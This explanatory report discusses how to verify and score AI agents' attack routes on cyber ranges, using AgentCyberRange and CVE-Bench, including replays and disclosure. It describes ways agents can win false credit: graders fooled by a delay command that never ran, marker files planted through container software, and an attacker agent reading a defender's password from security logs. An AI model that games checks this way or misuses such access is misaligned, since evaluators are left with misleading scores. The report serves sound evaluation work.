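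A log entry may also show an attempt that had no effect. For one type of database attack, CVE-Bench's original grader looked for a delay command in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%. On a range, a record of a login attempt is similarly weak evidence unless it also shows that a session opened.

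Evaluators should send the records straight to a machine that no agent can reach. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights could delete them or use the information in them, as the attacker did when it found a defender's new password in the security logs. The scripted run can also test the recording, because each of the eight edges should leave the expected entry. In the study of AI defenders, one machine lacked the monitoring software, and a test like this would probably have exposed the gap before the evaluation began.

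Clock accuracy matters when an agent reaches the planned hosts in a different order. Suppose the agent logs in to the file server at 10:00 and breaks into the web server from there at 10:01. If the web server's clock is two minutes slow, it records the break-in at 9:59, and the logs appear to support the planned route, in which the web server comes first. When every clock is within e seconds of the true time, the order of two events is certain only if their recorded times differ by more than 2e. Clocks accurate to a second would settle this case.

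When processes run concurrently, each attacker, defender and background job should have its own address and login key, so that every session can be traced to one of them. Otherwise, the file server could be unable to distinguish two agents on a shared machine. These records are probably more of a burden on staff time than on storage, because someone has to set them up on every host and check that they work.

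### How AgentCyberRange resets and verifies

Liu and colleagues built several of these checks into AgentCyberRange. It has 15 web applications containing 110 known flaws, and eight ranges with 156 internal hosts, of which 43 belong to a planned attack chain. For each attempt, the software starts an isolated container for the agent and a separate copy of the target systems, monitors whether the targets are ready, and cleans up after the run. It also records how each run ended, so that evaluators can distinguish a technical failure from an agent's failure.

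The web verifier first checks the effect, then compares the exploit's address with the reference. For a database attack, the exploit has to read a random string stored in the database. CVE-Bench's grader checks only the effect, so its result doesn't show which of two flaws of the same type produced that effect.

The ranges have no equivalent of the address check. Their verifier periodically looks for marker files, so it couldn't distinguish S-F from W-F. The instructions warn agents that markers placed through the container software don't count and that "the scorer can tell", but it is unclear how, since the check that Liu and colleagues describe looks only for the file. A record of which process wrote the file would let the scorer detect such markers.

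The sample instructions also give the markers fixed names. If a reset failed, the next agent would get credit for the previous agent's marker before doing anything. Adding a run-specific code to each name would prevent this.

In AgentCyberRange, a program between the agent and its model saves each request and response with a timestamp, which is enough to establish which agent asked for each command and in what order. Liu and colleagues don't describe any login records from the hosts, though, so a session that another process had opened could be hard to trace.

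They don't report a measurement of the verifier's effect. Measuring it would require, for example, scoring the same runs with and without the address comparison, or comparing the markers with login records. GPT-5.5 had the highest average success rates, at 16.1% on the web tasks and 31.7% on the ranges, but these figures don't measure how much false credit the design prevented. The CVE-Bench repairs are better evidence that a stricter check can change a score substantially, although they concern single attacks rather than routes.

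### Replaying the run without the password

If the login records show that the agent entered the example network by S-F, the evaluators may still want to know whether it could have taken the planned route. They restore the snapshot and remove only the factory password. They repeat the scripted runs to check that this didn't break a planned edge, and save the result as a new snapshot. Then they run the same model from that snapshot ten times, with the same prompt and no memory of the first run.

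Suppose the agent breaks into the web server, uses the stored password and reaches the payroll records in six of the ten replays. This would show that the agent can complete the planned route when the shortcut is closed, but its success rate would be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%. The evaluators should count only the replays that the login records confirm as S-W-F-M-G, because the agent might find another unmodelled edge.

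The first run still used S-F. The replays are evidence of what the agent could have done. If the evaluators credited the first run with W-F because of the replays, they would add a step to its record that never happened. They should record the successes as results of the replays.

Evaluators can test the first run itself by replaying its saved commands on the repaired range, in the same order and without the model. If everything works as before until the login to the file server fails, that login depended on the factory password. This check requires few resources, but it can break for irrelevant reasons, such as a changed address or a command that depended on timing. It also can't show what the agent would have tried next.

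One replay with the model isn't enough because agents vary from run to run. An agent that completes the planned route 60% of the time will fail a single replay 40% of the time. In three attempts at the AgentCyberRange web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws, but it found 14 only once. The average success rate implies that it found five in all three attempts. On one range, GPT-5.5 failed to exploit a service with an existing tool in one attempt, then wrote its own exploit in another and took over the host.

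Ten replays give a good chance of finding out whether the agent can complete the planned route at all. If its true success rate is 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one replay will succeed. Ten failures don't prove that it can't complete the route, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%.

To measure how much the password helped, the evaluators also need ten runs with the password in place, because the first run may have been lucky. They can then subtract one success rate from the other, the same kind of comparison that Shao and colleagues use to measure an inflated score. If the agent reached the records in nine runs with the password and six without it, the gap would be 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 18 points. The evaluators would need more runs to be confident that the password had made a difference.

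At the median costs Constantin reports for Zero Energy, ten replays would cost about $1,700 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,300 with GPT-6 Astra. These costs are small compared with the five months it took to build the range. The replays would run for about 154 and 426 hours in total, respectively, but they can overlap. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra must have overlapped to fit into its four days of testing, from 10 to 13 November. Thesis9 describes AISI's plan to test an outside start separately, which could serve as such a replay if AISI also repairs the router.

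### Three rules for an unmodelled edge

Once the evaluators have confirmed S-F, they must decide how to score it. They could give no credit, credit the agent with access to the file server but not with an edge, or add S-F to the graph and rescore every agent.

Giving no credit makes sense if the test is meant to measure particular skills. The designers wanted to know whether an agent could break into a web application and find a stored password, and this agent did neither. Under this rule, the evaluators don't have to judge how impressive the shortcut was, and old scores don't change. But the agent loses credit because of the evaluators' mistake, and a low score could give a false sense of safety, since the agent did reach the payroll records.

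Crediting the access describes the run more fully. The agent held three of the network's six targets (the file server, the management server and the payroll records) and took two planned edges after its unexpected entry. Someone who wants to know how far an attacker could get needs the number of targets held. The graph doesn't have to change, but the evaluators still can't calculate path optimality. AgentCyberRange's markers also credit access this way on the ranges, where any legitimate way into a host counts. For the web tasks, Liu and colleagues check unlisted flaws by hand and recommend interpreting them separately from the main score.

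Adding the edge is the best rule for comparing routes, because it treats alike all agents that use the password. But the evaluators can rescore old runs only if they kept enough evidence. If they saved only flags, they can't tell which earlier agents used S-F. They should also give the corrected graph a new version number, so that nobody compares an old score with a new one.

The same applies if the evaluators remove the password instead. The original graph is then right again, but agents tested before and after the repair faced different ranges. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity agents that improve themselves, handles a similar problem sensibly. It uses version 2.1.0 of CVE-Bench because of the flaws in the original. It lists GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% score on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, but does not use it as a direct comparison.

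Crediting only the access is probably the best default, because it makes no false claim about the route and evaluators can apply it immediately. They can add the edge later if the old records allow fair rescoring. Giving no credit fits better in a separate score that measures only the planned skills.

### What to disclose

Evaluators don't have to settle on one rule if they publish the details readers need to apply another. A short entry would be enough for the factory-password run and its replays.

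| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned edges confirmed by login records | F-M, M-G |
| Unassigned steps | one, from outside to the file server with the factory account |
| Targets reached | 3 of 6 |
| Edge coverage | 2/8 on the original graph, 3/9 on the corrected one |
| Path optimality | no connected route on the original graph, 1 on the corrected one |
| Replays without the password | planned route completed in 6 of 10 |

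An unassigned step is one that the scorer can't match to an edge in the graph, either because the graph has no such edge or because the evidence is missing. Evaluators should report which reason applies. If the login record is lost and the agent took over the web server at some point in the run, they may be unable to tell whether it used S-F or W-F, and should then leave the step unassigned. On the original graph, coverage would lie between 2/8 and 4/8, and they should report both limits.

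Readers also need to know which checks the evaluators carried out, whether any failed, and which runs they excluded. Zhu and colleagues recommend that when evaluators can't avoid a fault, they describe their attempts to reduce it and estimate its effect on the results. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu's team assessed, eight had no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Corrections should stay visible after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to its published safety documentation. In an entry for 22 September 2026, it reports that it revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because of a misconfiguration. An entry for a corrected attack route should give the old and new scores, the edge that changed, and the agents that the evaluators could not rescore.
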